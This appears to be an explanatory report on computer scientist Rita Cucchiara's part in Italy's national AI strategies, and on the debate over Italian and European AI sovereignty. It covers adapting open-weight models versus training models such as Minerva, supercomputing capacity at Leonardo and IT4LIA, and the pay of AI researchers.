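# Rita Cucchiara on Italian and European AI sovereignty and national AI strategy

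## What part has Rita Cucchiara played in Italy's AI strategies?

Rita Cucchiara is an Italian computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that extracts information from images and video. She is from Modena, received her doctorate from Bologna in 1993, and has been a full professor at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia (UNIMORE) since 2005. She runs the university's AImageLab, which has more than 60 researchers, teachers and students, and has co-written over 600 papers, according to her CV on UNIMORE's website, from about March 2025. Later that year, the university elected her rector for a term running from 1 November 2025 to 2031. She won the second round by 565.3 weighted votes to 547.8 and became the first woman to hold the post in the university's nearly 850 years, according to focusUnimore's *Rita Cucchiara sarà la prossima Rettrice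 Unimore* (2025).

Cucchiara has advised Italian governments on AI since 2018. Much of that advice concerns technological sovereignty, the ability of a country or the EU to build, run and control the technology it relies on without depending on the goodwill of foreign suppliers or governments. The argument is mostly about foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are one type. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters other people can download and run. An open-source model must also have public data and code, though many people use the term loosely. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task, a language or a company.

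Compute is the processing capacity, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), used to train and run AI models. An AI Factory is a centre, chosen by the EU, that gives researchers, companies and public bodies access to a supercomputer, data and technical support. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, includes duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the law's term for foundation models.

### Advisory posts since 2018

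The Ministry of Economic Development put Cucchiara on an expert panel in 2018 to help define a national AI strategy, and the panel worked until 2020. In her CV she describes the result as a strategy approved in 2020. That may overstate its status, since the *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026*, from the government's Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), calls the ministry's 2020 document "Proposals". In 2020–2021 she coordinated the AI panel for the research ministry's National Research Programme 2021–2027. She joined the working group behind the Strategic Programme for 2022–2024 in 2021, and the committee behind the Strategy for 2024–2026 in 2023–2024. She calls herself a co-drafter of both documents.

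From 2018 to 2021, Cucchiara directed the national AI laboratory of CINI, the Italian universities' computer science consortium, which then coordinated 55 universities and more than a thousand members. This role made her an obvious choice for ministers who wanted to invite someone to represent academic AI research.

She has also sat on three boards that matter for AI policy. She lists her terms as 2017–2025 at the Italian Institute of Technology, a large research foundation, and 2022–2025 at the FAIR foundation (Future AI Research). Italy set up FAIR with EU recovery money to link its AI research centres, and the foundation later backed the Minerva language models. She lists her term on the board of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning laboratories, as "2020–today".

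The drafting jobs have ended, since the documents are finished. In her CV from March 2025, she used "today" for open-ended posts, so "2025" probably marks a board term due to expire that year. The CV is too early to confirm whether either board term did expire, or whether she kept the ELLIS seat once she became rector.

Some of her other ties are relevant to interpreting her views. She has been a director of Prometeia since 2021, and her university does research on financial data for the company. She has also worked with the Italian banking association's training arm on proposed amendments to the AI Act. UNIMORE has hosted a joint technology centre with the American chip designer Nvidia since 2020, and in 2025 she listed researchers at Meta and Amazon among her scientific collaborators. She therefore works with foreign technology suppliers while writing about dependence on foreign technology.

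### The two strategies compared

In 2021, three ministries published the Italian Government's *Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence 2022-2024*, a list of 24 policies. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, before AgID released a summary of the programme's successor in April 2024 and the full text in July.

The diagnosis on research and talent hardly changed. The 2021 drafters described good science, but in laboratories that were too small and scattered, with badly paid researchers. Italy spent 1.45% of GDP on research against an EU average of 2.38%, and PhD researchers earned €15,343 a year, compared with €48,027 in Germany. In a 2020 survey of the CINI laboratory, which Cucchiara then directed, fewer than one in five members were women. The drafters proposed more doctorates, funded chairs, grants for researchers returning to Italy on their old salary, and a national network of research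 hubs, an idea FAIR later carried out. For most of these proposals, the government named only a "possible source of investment", often a general fund, such as a €600 million fund for young researchers that did not specifically target AI.

By 2024 the recovery money had paid for many new researchers, nearly all on temporary contracts. The committee warned that when the money ran out, the system would probably become unsustainable and that Italy would lose the people it had just trained. It asked for an extraordinary hiring plan covering tenure-track researchers and both grades of professor, and pointed to Germany, which had set aside €500 million for 150 new AI professorships. It is hard to say how large a commitment the committee had in mind, because it put no figure on the Italian plan and explained in the chapter on monitoring that it had judged actions by effectiveness alone, not cost.

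The plans for computing and data changed more. The 2021 programme included a shared platform to connect research data, software libraries and computing centres, plus an interoperable pool of public-administration data. For processing power, it relied on the supercomputers Italy already had. The 2024 committee wrote that Italy must keep investing in physical computing infrastructure, but it didn't propose buying any, perhaps because Italy had the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna by then. One of its two infrastructure actions deals with congestion on telecommunications networks. The other is a national register of datasets and models, which the committee treated as infrastructure in its own right. Every publicly funded project would have to register the datasets it used and the models it produced. Guidelines would set out who could reuse what, and rights holders would receive fair compensation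 when someone used their material for profit.

The biggest change concerned nationally developed models. In 2021 there was no programme to build large ones. The nearest measure was an open collection of Italian texts, recordings and terminology on which others could train language models, meant to narrow the gap between Italian firms and the large technology companies with private data. Three years later the committee proposed competitive funding, with private partners, for large language models and large multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), built on Italian and other languages. They would serve particular fields such as health and public administration, under conditions including transparent training data, protection for authors and smaller, more energy-efficient designs. Funding would come in stages, so that weak projects could drop out. The English edition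 mistakenly puts this under the heading "Large Molecule Models", where the Italian original, *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026*, has only the abbreviation "LMM".

The committee admitted in the same passage that the investment needed for foundation models was often too large for Italy. Its focus on chosen fields looks like a response to that problem, but the committee never said how good a specialised Italian model would have to be for a ministry or hospital to prefer it to a foreign one.

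The models serve a broader aim, the first in the 2024 document. AI systems built from a "country-specific perspective" should preserve what makes Italian industry distinctive, "avoiding their dilution due to the importation of systems developed in other countries". The committee reasoned roughly that if Italian firms all buy the same generic product, they lose the differences they compete on, and Italy comes to depend on suppliers who may not offer adequate guarantees. It also saw a risk of what it called cultural homogenisation, because most generative systems come from abroad and carry foreign ideas and values into Italian public life. In the Italian text, the committee also wanted guidelines to steer public bodies that develop their own applications towards platforms developed in Italy.

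The 2024 committee's position is more protective than the government's in 2021, when it wrote that "Italy's AI is a European AI" and that only common European action could lead to strategic autonomy. It still falls short of self-sufficiency. The committee also wanted Italian research groups to connect with the major international development platforms, and it feared slow adoption at least as much as the adoption of foreign AI. Its own figures weaken the dilution argument, since only 15% of small and medium-sized Italian firms had started an AI pilot project in 2022, and imported AI can't have a diluting effect in a firm that uses no AI. Dilution is a reasonable worry about the future, but the committee didn't measure it.

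It is hard to tell how much of the strategies is Cucchiara's work. In 2021 she was one of nine people whom the ministries, as formal authors, thanked for their contribution. In 2024 she was one of fourteen committee members. AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l’Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024) lists the whole committee, including the theologian Paolo Benanti and the engineer Maria Chiara Carrozza, and adds that a secretariat at AgID helped with the drafting. Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria, coordinated the committee. Members of such a committee compromise on wording, and they write to support a government that has its own priorities. Her membership is good evidence that she found the document acceptable as a whole, but little evidence of whether she wrote, liked or argued against the sentence on dilution.

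### The 2023 memorandum

In 2023, the year she joined the strategy committee, Cucchiara set out her own view in a long memorandum to the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. The memorandum, *Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro nel tempo della AI-based Economy*, dated 15 November, divides recent economic history by what gives companies power. At the start of the century, power came from people's know-how, and the most successful firms were those that could protect it. In the 2010s it came from data, and passed to the companies that held it, including Google, Amazon and Alibaba, but also firms that guarded their own industrial data well. In the third stage, which she calls an "AI-based economy", power comes from a new form of knowledge that machines learn from data under the control of human experts.

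The slogan rests on the technical claim that a trained neural network holds knowledge in its internal representations (the "latent space"). People often cannot read this knowledge directly, but the network can apply it to many tasks. If so, a company that hands its data and expertise to someone else's model gives away part of what it knows how to do, as well as the data. This is why she repeatedly ties AI to the protection of know-how.

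Cucchiara is impatient with talk of intelligent machines as "a new biological species". She sees AI as a product of science and engineering, and thinks public debate too rarely starts from how it works. But she also describes it as a very powerful technology "largely in the hands of a few" and used by many, and accepts that without regulation, manipulation, opacity and excessive control over information are real dangers. She considers job losses a concrete risk too, especially in the middle of the labour market, and argues that workers and firms should adapt quickly and deliberately, before change is forced on them. In support, she points out that earlier industrial revolutions transformed skills and eventually brought prosperity and work, though applying this to AI is more a hope than an argument.

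On industry her position is more mixed than the word sovereignty suggests. Most factory applications, she writes, rest on ready-made "backbones", general components that companies can buy on the market, above all from big technology firms. She doesn't object to that. What each manufacturer needs is its own system on top, because it cannot afford to share its know-how. From this follow her requests to the state:

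- money for companies to build proprietary AI systems, and training for their technicians and managers;
- joint projects that bring together manufacturers from one supply chain, research centres, and Italian IT firms and start-ups, which could work directly or indirectly with "big international players";
- similar projects in sectors where she thinks national production is necessary, among them defence, telecommunications, energy, space and health;
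- tax relief and other strong incentives for serious training.

She concedes that it is hard to get firms in the same supply chain to cooperate, but she thinks the investment is so large that they have no choice.

Cucchiara estimated that building a large language model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, and said only big technology companies had done it. She hoped for European or national alternatives soon, and asked for "even greater" investment so that Italy could develop systems for its own language, law and culture, with certification that they were trustworthy. She also noted that such models cannot by themselves guarantee, for example, faithful use of sources, though purpose-built interfaces help. She thought Italy and Europe were already at the forefront in finance, because banks and insurers, rather than social media companies, own the data there. This is a good point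 about data ownership, but she also held a directorship in the financial sector.

Cucchiara wrote that companies were coming to see "non-adoption" as the greatest risk in AI, and she wanted to add a second risk, "non-production". In her view, using AI is necessary, but a country that only uses it loses the ability to compete.

Her requests of Europe are less specific. She calls the European scale "necessary" for competing with American and Asian giants, and says the concentration of power in few hands is a problem to settle at European and international level. As evidence that Europe has not missed its chance, she cites its spread of university expertise and the projects growing out of ELLIS, one of them under Italian coordination for the first time. Such networks are real achievements, but they produce research and trained people, and she does not explain how these would lead to products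 that European firms buy.

Cucchiara says that academic AI in Italy is "absolutely undersized" and that the country is short even of trainers. She also says that young researchers on temporary contracts leave every day for places where pay is orders of magnitude higher. That is an exaggeration, but the gap is large. In 2021, PhD researchers in Germany earned about three times as much as those in Italy, and those in Switzerland earned between four and five times as much. She has asked for a national hiring campaign for university teachers, as in France and Germany.

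Several of these requests reappeared in the committee's strategy eight months later, including the hiring plan, models for the Italian language and the warning against merely buying what others make. She and the committee agreed on those points, but all three ideas were common among Italian AI researchers, so nobody can tell from the overlap who brought them. Their tone differed on imports. Cucchiara expected Italian firms to build on foreign components and work with foreign companies, and she worried about who keeps the know-how, but her memorandum contains nothing quite like the committee's fear that imported systems in themselves dilute Italian strengths. Neither she nor the committee attached sums to their requests.

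### What became of the 2024 plans

The committee had foreseen that its strategy might fail in execution and listed "ineffectiveness" among the risks. As a remedy, it proposed a Foundation for Artificial Intelligence under the direct control of the prime minister's office. The foundation would run the register of datasets and models, manage a dedicated fund, coordinate the separate actions and publish a yearly progress report. AgID's summary of April 2024, *Strategia Italiana per l’Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), already included both the national repository and the foundation.

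The strategy's last year, 2026, is ending, and it is unclear whether either of them exists. This matters more than a delay to a single project would, because the committee had given the foundation the job of checking whether the rest of the strategy was being carried out.

Progress is easier to see in public administration. AgID included the strategy's goals for public bodies in its three-year IT plan. In slides for a December webinar, AgID (2025) described the plan as turning those goals into lines of action, such as raising officials' awareness of AI. An existing agency can do this kind of work without a new institution.

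Italy also has a national AI law, Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025, which AgID's *Artificial Intelligence* page presents alongside the strategy. The law creates no new obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act, in line with the committee's warning against adding national rules to European ones. One provision mentions the sovereignty of the state, but it concerns unlawful interference in democratic debate rather than who builds the technology.

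The government announced one billion euros with the law. The committee had wanted a standing fund inside the foundation, which the foundation's own revenues could top up. An announced total is weaker than such a fund. From the total alone, a university cannot know whether there will be posts to replace the temporary ones, nor can a laboratory know whether anyone will pay for an Italian model.

To implement the law, the government sent parliament a draft decree on 3 July 2026, more than nine months after the law's date. The decree would align national rules with the AI Act, and it covers the powers of the national authorities and the use of AI in training. The title of the draft, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), refers to authorities in the plural, whereas the committee had proposed one specialised agency for both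 supervision and the oversight of certifiers.

Cucchiara has stayed close to the people in charge of Italy's AI policy. In June 2026 she was the main guest on a panel about universities and companies at Forum PA, a public-administration conference. Sassuolo 2000's *La Rettrice Unimore porta l’intelligenza artificiale dentro l’alleanza* (2026) included a photograph of her beside Mario Nobile, who headed AgID when the strategy came out. Her appearance there doesn't show what she thinks of the law or the committee's unfinished plans, but she is still concerned with know-how. "Companies come to us for know-how, not for low-cost labor," she told the newspaper La Repubblica in April 2026, according to the English version her laboratory published, AImageLab's *Rita Cucchiara’s Interview on La Repubblica* (2026).

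## Does she think Italy and Europe should build their own foundation models?

In the April 2026 interview with La Repubblica, Cucchiara said (in translation), "We do not compete with OpenAI or large language models." According to an English paraphrase by her laboratory, AImageLab, her university instead adapts open-source models to particular industrial problems, from manufacturing to finance. "Open-source" probably means open-weight here, because the developers of most strong downloadable models keep their training data secret.

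By "we" she most likely meant UNIMORE. In the same interview she said that companies "come to us" for know-how, where "us" is plainly the university. Two months later, at Forum PA, she said that Italy must work both to use AI responsibly and to produce it, the news site Bologna 2000 reported. She also can't have meant that UNIMORE avoids large language models altogether, because one of the three research strands at its new AI Center covers generative models and large multimodal language models, according to the local news outlet Reggionline.

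What she wants Italy to produce is less clear. At Forum PA she proposed starting from the data, regions and supply chains that make Italian industry recognisable, and mentioned car-making, biomedical firms and food. A company could build systems for those sectors on top of a foreign model. She had gone further in 2023, when she hoped for European or national alternatives to the big technology companies' models, and she then co-drafted a strategy that proposed funding Italian ones. But she doesn't appear to have said publicly whether Italy should pay to train a general-purpose model from scratch. Nor does she appear to have commented publicly on Minerva, the best-known academic attempt, though she sat on the board of the foundation that backed it.

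### How a company adapts an open-weight model

The approach she described for UNIMORE usually goes roughly like this:

1. The company picks an open-weight model. The licence has to allow commercial use, and the model has to be small enough for the machines the company can afford.
2. Engineers and the company's own experts collect examples of the work, such as a technician's question paired with the answer an experienced colleague would give.
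3. The engineers fine-tune the model on these examples, adjusting its parameters (or a small set of added ones) until its answers resemble the experts'. For facts that change often, such as a parts list, they may leave the parameters alone and use software that finds the right document and supplies it along with the question.
4. They test the result on cases it hasn't seen, then install it on the company's own servers, so that questions and documents never leave the building.

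The know-how Cucchiara wants firms to protect enters the system in the second step. She wrote in her 2023 memorandum that experts who annotate training data express this know-how directly in their annotations.

Vincenzo Masucci of the Italian company Expert.ai gave an example at Ital-IA, a national AI conference held in Naples in 2024. Expert.ai had made a system that uses manufacturers' manuals to answer questions about scanners from technicians and hospital staff. One manual's copyright holder had forbidden Expert.ai to put it online, so the company had to work on it locally with an in-house model. Expert.ai had also built its own language model from Mixtral, an open-weight model by the French company Mistral, to get around privacy problems, according to the minutes of the discussion, CINI's *Tavola Rotonda*.

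Renting a customized model is a halfway option. Roberta Piscitelli of Amazon Web Services told the same audience that Amazon fine-tunes a copy of a model for each customer inside a private network, and doesn't use the customer's data to retrain the main model. That may be enough for many firms, but they have to trust Amazon to keep that promise and continue renting its machines. A firm with the weights on its own server decides who sees its data and when the system changes, and can keep using the model even if the developer goes bankrupt.

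A company still has no control over the original training. The developers of Llama and Mistral have not disclosed their training data, as Sapienza NLP's *Minerva Tech Page* points out, so the company can test for errors and biases but can't trace them to their source. It also can't make the developer release a successor, or release it on the same terms.

Others in Italian industry also favour adaptation. Fabio Momola, an executive at the IT group Engineering, said in December 2026 that the way forward for Italy and Europe is to specialise models, as Remia (2026) reported in *Ia, Momola (Engineering)*. Large IT groups have a commercial interest in this approach because they can sell specialisation services.

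### Minerva and the case for training from scratch

Roberto Navigli's research group at Sapienza University of Rome took the other route, building the Minerva models within FAIR and training them on the Leonardo supercomputer of Cineca, the Italian universities' computing consortium. A 3-billion-parameter version came out in April 2024 and a 7-billion-parameter one in November, according to Sapienza's *The Italian way to future chatbots* (2024). The larger model's training data contained 2.48 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 46% of them were Italian, another 46% English and the rest computer code, based on the figures in Orlando, Moroni and colleagues' *Minerva LLMs* (2024).

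The best-supported benefit is efficiency. A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and one made for English splits Italian words into more tokens than necessary. On Italian Wikipedia, Mistral-7B used 2.05 tokens per word and Minerva-7B used 1.56, about a quarter fewer, which makes answers faster and cheaper. This favours training from scratch, because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally inherits its vocabulary. However, Google's Gemma-7B also used only 1.56 tokens per word, with a vocabulary five times as large as Minerva's, so a foreign developer with a big enough vocabulary can handle Italian just as efficiently without making it a priority.

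The evidence on quality is weaker. Across ten tests translated from English, Minerva-7B averaged 60.0, slightly behind Mistral-7B at 60.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at 61.3. It clearly beat LLaMAntino-2, an Italian adaptation of Meta's older Llama 2, which averaged 55.5. A weak starting model probably explains much of that gap, since Mistral-7B also beat LLaMAntino-2 with no Italian adaptation, so the result is limited evidence that training from scratch works better than adaptation.

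Orlando and colleagues concede that automatically translated tests are "far from ideal". Such tests can't show whether Minerva handles questions about Italian law or culture better than foreign models do. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because almost all the Italian text in its training data came from general web pages. The encyclopedia, books and legal texts that the group added made up less than half of one per cent of that text.

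Minerva has a stronger claim on openness. Its training data is available online, so researchers can study how the data affects the model's behaviour, which they can't do when a developer publishes only the weights. *AI, Stanford* (Licata, 2026) reports a similar complaint from researchers at Stanford that even open-weight models limit science. Minerva isn't fully open either. The European Open Source AI Index lists a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, but no explicit code and no datasheet describing the data.

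The description "from scratch" also has limits, because Navigli's group copied Mistral's architecture and used other models to turn the base model into a chatbot. A Mistral-based model translated training conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4 translated safety examples, and a Llama-based model judged answers. Minerva would still run if those models disappeared, but it would have been much harder to make without them.

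In June 2026 Sapienza and its spin-off company Babelscape launched ChatMinerva, an assistant that can also read images, search the web and handle documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Navigli said it was built "with far more passion than budget", and it made mistakes when Longo tested it in *How does ChatMinerva respond?* (2026). He asked how much a brick weighs if it weighs a kilo plus half a brick, and ChatMinerva answered 1.5 kilos instead of two, which ChatGPT got right. It also summarised a news item when he had asked for an article. Antonio Cisternino, an AI researcher at the University of Pisa, blamed the model's small size, calling its 7 billion parameters "very few now".

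A version with 20 billion parameters followed in November. Pulcini (2026) describes it in *MinarvaE* as a reasoning model with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The reasoning should help with riddles like the one about the brick. But the model is still small even by Italian standards, since the start-up Domyn has models with about 260 and 355 billion parameters. A company looking for the strongest base model to adapt would have little reason to start with Minerva, unless it needs to know exactly what data the model was trained on.

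### Navigli and Stamile on owning a model

Navigli's main argument for Minerva is that Italy needs the skills to create and manage its own models, so that it doesn't depend exclusively on others. He made this argument at the 2024 conference, where he chaired a round table on Italian language models. According to the minutes, which paraphrase the speakers, Claudio Stamile of the telecoms company Fastweb said that having an Italian model was not crucial in itself. He thought it mattered more to create an Italian ecosystem around the models, with universities, private initiatives and young researchers who stay in the country. Navigli answered that today's foreign models work well, but that Italy needs its own skills because the owners of those models can change the licence or restrict access.

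They were closer than this makes them sound. Fastweb was preparing its own Italian-trained models and signing agreements with publishers for the data, and Navigli's conclusion was about skills as much as ownership. They disagree about whether Italy could keep those skills without training models. A country full of good fine-tuners probably couldn't start training models again quickly if it had to. Choosing a vocabulary, filtering a trillion words of web text and keeping a long training run stable are different jobs from fine-tuning, and people learn them by doing them.

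The licence risk is narrower than Navigli's warning suggests. Under a licence like Apache 2.0, a developer can't take back a version that people have already downloaded. The developer could still refuse to release the next version openly, which would matter more as the old one became outdated. Minerva would be a poor replacement if foreign developers stopped releasing weights, but the people who made it could train something better if the government then funded them. That seems a good reason to keep funding a team like Navigli's, but a weak reason to make ministries use its models.

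Cucchiara's concern about "non-production" fits Navigli's argument, while her advice to companies is closer to Stamile's. The two are compatible because a manufacturer can adapt whichever model works best today while the state pays a few groups to keep training models.

### ELLIOT, a European project she is close to

Her laboratory, AImageLab, does some of both. Through the lab and its local branch of the ELLIS network, UNIMORE takes part in ELLIOT, an EU project to develop open foundation models that learn from text, images, video, sensor readings and satellite data, according to the Modena ELLIS Unit's *UNIMORE joins the Horizon Europe project ELLIOT*. The university was due to host the project's partners for three days in March 2026, a month before La Repubblica published her remark about OpenAI.

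ELLIOT has €25 million for 30 organisations in 12 countries and runs from July 2025 to June 2029, according to ELLIS's *New EU Project ELLIOT Aims to Advance Multimodal Generalist Foundation Models* (2025). The partners promise to publish the models, datasets and training methods so that others can reproduce the work. The project goes well beyond adapting models that others have released. It also suits a computer vision laboratory better than competing to build chatbots would.

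ELLIOT's budget is modest, though, averaging a little over €800,000 per partner across four years. Cucchiara said in 2023 that one large language model costs tens of millions of dollars. The partners can use European supercomputers, but the money also has to cover applications from journalism to robotics and the training of young researchers. Her participation in ELLIOT is decent evidence that she supports building open models at European scale, but much weaker evidence that she expects them to replace American ones, and it isn't a statement about national policy.

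### Is adaptation a safe bet in late 2026?

Adaptation works only as long as somebody keeps releasing good weights. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, which is awkward for a strategy meant to reduce dependence. Europe's main answer is Mistral, which launched its trillion-parameter Large 4 on 6 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centres, and that the training covered more than 160 languages, including every official EU language.

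Mistral released the weights later that month, after three more weeks of training. It reported that the model scored 48% on an index of coding ability, level with China's GLM-5.3, and 51% on a cybersecurity index, behind two Chinese models at 56% and 57%. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred it to three Chinese rivals but chose Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 over it 78% of the time. Mistral chose which results to publish, so they may make the model look better than it is. Even so, an Italian company that wants a strong model to adapt no longer has to use a Chinese one.

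Even the compressed version of Mistral's Large 4 needs four Nvidia B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs to run locally, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. A bank can buy them, but a small ceramics firm near Modena would probably pick a much smaller model, which may be good enough for answering questions about its own kilns.

Large 4 also shows that the licence risk exists inside Europe. Its predecessor had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but three days after the launch Mistral's documentation listed the new model's licence only as "coming soon", according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Franzen reported that Mistral was expected to write its own licence. A custom licence need not be restrictive, but a company planning to build products on the model has to check the terms first, and check them again for each new model.

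A company can protect itself against much of this by keeping the examples its experts wrote in the second step. The fine-tuned weights are tied to one model, but if Mistral's terms get worse or the Chinese releases stop, the company can fine-tune another model on the same examples and test it again, as long as someone is still releasing a model worth switching to. That takes time and money, but far less than training a foundation model, and it supports Cucchiara's view that manufacturers should above all keep their know-how.

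## What computing power and which people does she say Italy needs?

A manufacturer that adapts an open-weight model needs GPUs and people who know how to use them. Cucchiara thinks Italy should share the GPUs and pay the people better. She spoke about pay herself in an April 2026 interview, but her view on GPUs is available only as a paraphrase by her laboratory, AImageLab. The laboratory describes the new AI centre in Modena as shared infrastructure for research and industry, and as part of a wider effort to maintain technological sovereignty. It also reports her view that Europe must invest in infrastructure, research and talent or come to depend on imported know-how.

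Sharing GPUs makes economic sense because a firm that fine-tunes a model twice a year would leave its own idle most of the time, while a university laboratory nearly always has someone waiting to use them. Speaking beside Cucchiara at Forum PA, AgID's Mario Nobile said he wanted universities, banks and large national organisations to guide small firms' technology choices, so that the firms don't each buy tools they don't need, Bologna 2000 reported. Cucchiara doesn't appear to have said how many GPUs Italy needs or who should pay for them.

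### The centre in Modena

UNIMORE opened its AI Center in its engineering department in March 2026. The main funder the university names is the Emilia-Romagna region, which used EU regional development money. The region gave €2 million, according to Reggionline, and the whole project cost over €3 million, according to UNIMORE. AImageLab says the university set up the center "in collaboration with NVIDIA". The university's announcement lists Nvidia as one of several partners, along with Tetra Pak, Eni and Nvidia's rival AMD.

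In January 2020 the computer science consortium CINI, whose AI laboratory Cucchiara then directed, announced that it would work with Nvidia, and the first Italian branch of Nvidia's AI Technology Center opened at UNIMORE (CINI, 2020). The partners wanted to give the laboratory's researchers around Italy access to new AI technology and to support students and start-ups.

The new centre has 25 servers with 101 GPUs and about 4 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). The university built up this equipment over years through donations, purchases and research grants, starting with a server the laboratory received in 2016 through Facebook's AI research programme. The building has room for 60 doctoral candidates and researchers, plus a co-working area for local companies. It is unclear on what terms those companies can use the GPUs. If the centre fills up, it will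 have fewer than two GPUs per researcher, which may leave few for the region's industry.

### Leonardo, LISA and IT4LIA

Bigger jobs go to Bologna, where Cineca, the universities' computing consortium, runs the national machines. UNIMORE's researchers already use millions of GPU hours there. The main machine, Leonardo, was the fourth most powerful supercomputer in the world when it opened in November 2022, according to Ubertini's *Il supercalcolatore di Bologna* (2022). LISA is an upgrade to Leonardo for AI work. IT4LIA, the Italian AI Factory, gives users access to Leonardo and LISA and is due to get its own supercomputer. Cucchiara's CV lists her as UNIMORE's contact for IT4LIA from 2025.

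Most of the figures below come from *The Italian HPC and AI infrastructure for Science and Innovation*, a set of slides by Bassini (2025), a manager at Cineca.

| System | GPUs | Stated speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | 250 petaflops (64-bit) | In production since 2023 |
| LISA | 1,344 Nvidia H100 | 5,000 petaflops (8-bit) | Apparently in place by April 2026 |
| IT4LIA's own machine | Perhaps 5,000 | Over 50,000 petaflops (8-bit) | Due in November 2026, not confirmed |

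Speeds aren't comparable between rows with different numbers of bits. Physicists usually need 64-bit numbers, while AI models can work with much less precise ones, which chips process many times faster. *IT4LIA AI Factory* (2026), a project description from April, gives a planned total of over 20,000 GPUs. Subtracting the 15,200 or so in Leonardo and LISA leaves an estimated 5,000 for the new machine.

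According to the same description, the new machine was still to be built. Cineca had planned to sign the contract in January and start full operation in November, but it is unclear whether it kept to that schedule. Zazoom's *Supercomputer i magnifici cinque* (2026) reports that five other new high-performance and quantum systems were inaugurated at the Bologna site in June 2026.

IT4LIA is a €430 million project, including €300 million in capital spending, compared with €290 million for Leonardo. The research ministry, national partners and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, fund it. Researchers, start-ups, small firms and public administrations get free or discounted access, according to OECD's *IT4LIA AI Factory* (2026). In September 2025 Cineca was also planning small trial projects with an answer in two to five days, and 30 pilot projects a year with expert help. These would suit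 a small ceramics firm much better than a normal research application.

Leonardo is almost full. During a talk by Cineca's president, Francesco Ubertini, on 2 April 2026, live data showed 98.7% of the machine in use, with 3,915 jobs running and another 1,400 waiting, according to FBK's *La potenza dietro l’AI* (2026). These figures are a snapshot and don't show how long people wait. A well-run supercomputer always has a queue, because the scheduling software needs jobs to fill the gaps. But before Leonardo was built, people doubted that Cineca could fill it, so the case for more shared capacity looks good. Companies, the first of which was Mistral, now account for 15% of its use.

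### What Leonardo could train

A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two of them produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, about the size of Minerva-7B, that gives:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) ≈ 10^23 operations

The standard A100 has a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might reach 40% of that. All 13,824 of Leonardo's GPUs together would then do about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second and finish in about 17 hours. (Leonardo has a custom A100, which is probably slightly faster.)

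No single user gets all of Leonardo. With 5% of it, the job would take two weeks and use about 234,000 GPU hours, just within the 250,000 that the larger of the two national grants in Bassini's slides allows over a year. If Modena's 101 GPUs are about as fast as Leonardo's, the same job would occupy all of them for more than three months. So the Modena centre makes sense for fine-tuning and experiments, which is what Cucchiara says UNIMORE does for companies.

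The largest laboratories no longer publish how much computing they use. Outside estimates for the biggest training runs of 2025 were around 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take Leonardo about nine years. The biggest runs of 2026 are probably larger still. FBK's article offers a rough check on the method, since it says Leonardo could have trained GPT-4, a model from 2023, in three to four months. Outsiders put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the rule then gives four and a half months. (The same article repeats an estimate that Leonardo has 6% of the world's computing power. That can't be right, because single companies own far more GPUs, and newer ones.)

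IT4LIA's own machine would narrow the gap. If it reached 40% of its planned 8-bit speed, it could do 5 × 10^26 operations in nine or ten months. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the whole run uses 8-bit precision and Cineca turns away all other users.

Mistral's Large 4, which took about two months to train on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, is a more realistic comparison. If those GPUs were of the current Blackwell generation, each was about seven times as fast as one of Leonardo's, and Leonardo would need about four months for the same work. Italy could therefore train a national model of that class, but only by closing its main research computer to nearly everyone else during that time. Training several small models a year would be easy by comparison. Italy can't keep up with the largest American laboratories using these machines, because those laboratories also need computing power for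 experiments and for hundreds of millions of users. These estimates support Cucchiara's statement that UNIMORE doesn't compete with OpenAI.

### Salaries and contracts

If a 7-billion-parameter model needs only two weeks on a twentieth of Leonardo, computing power isn't the main obstacle to making one. It also takes people who can collect and clean the data and who know what to do when training goes wrong. Cucchiara worries that these people leave. "It is not a problem of vocation, but of salaries," she told La Repubblica, according to AImageLab's translation.

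The remark goes against a habit that researchers complain about. In the preface to a survey by ADI (2024), an association of doctoral candidates and researchers, national secretary Rosa Fioravante writes that Italians recognise researchers for their vocation, dedication and self-denial, but almost never as professionals.

Italian doctoral researchers are paid less than German ones, but the threefold gap in the government's 2021 figures shrinks after tax, perhaps to about two to one, because Italy doesn't charge income tax on doctoral grants, while Germany taxes its doctoral researchers' salaries. Italia Libera (2023) calls Italian researchers the worst paid in Europe, but this is a campaigning article based on young activists' accounts, so the ranking needs better evidence. All these figures cover every subject, and low pay probably does more damage in Cucchiara's field than in most because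 AI researchers can also leave for technology companies.

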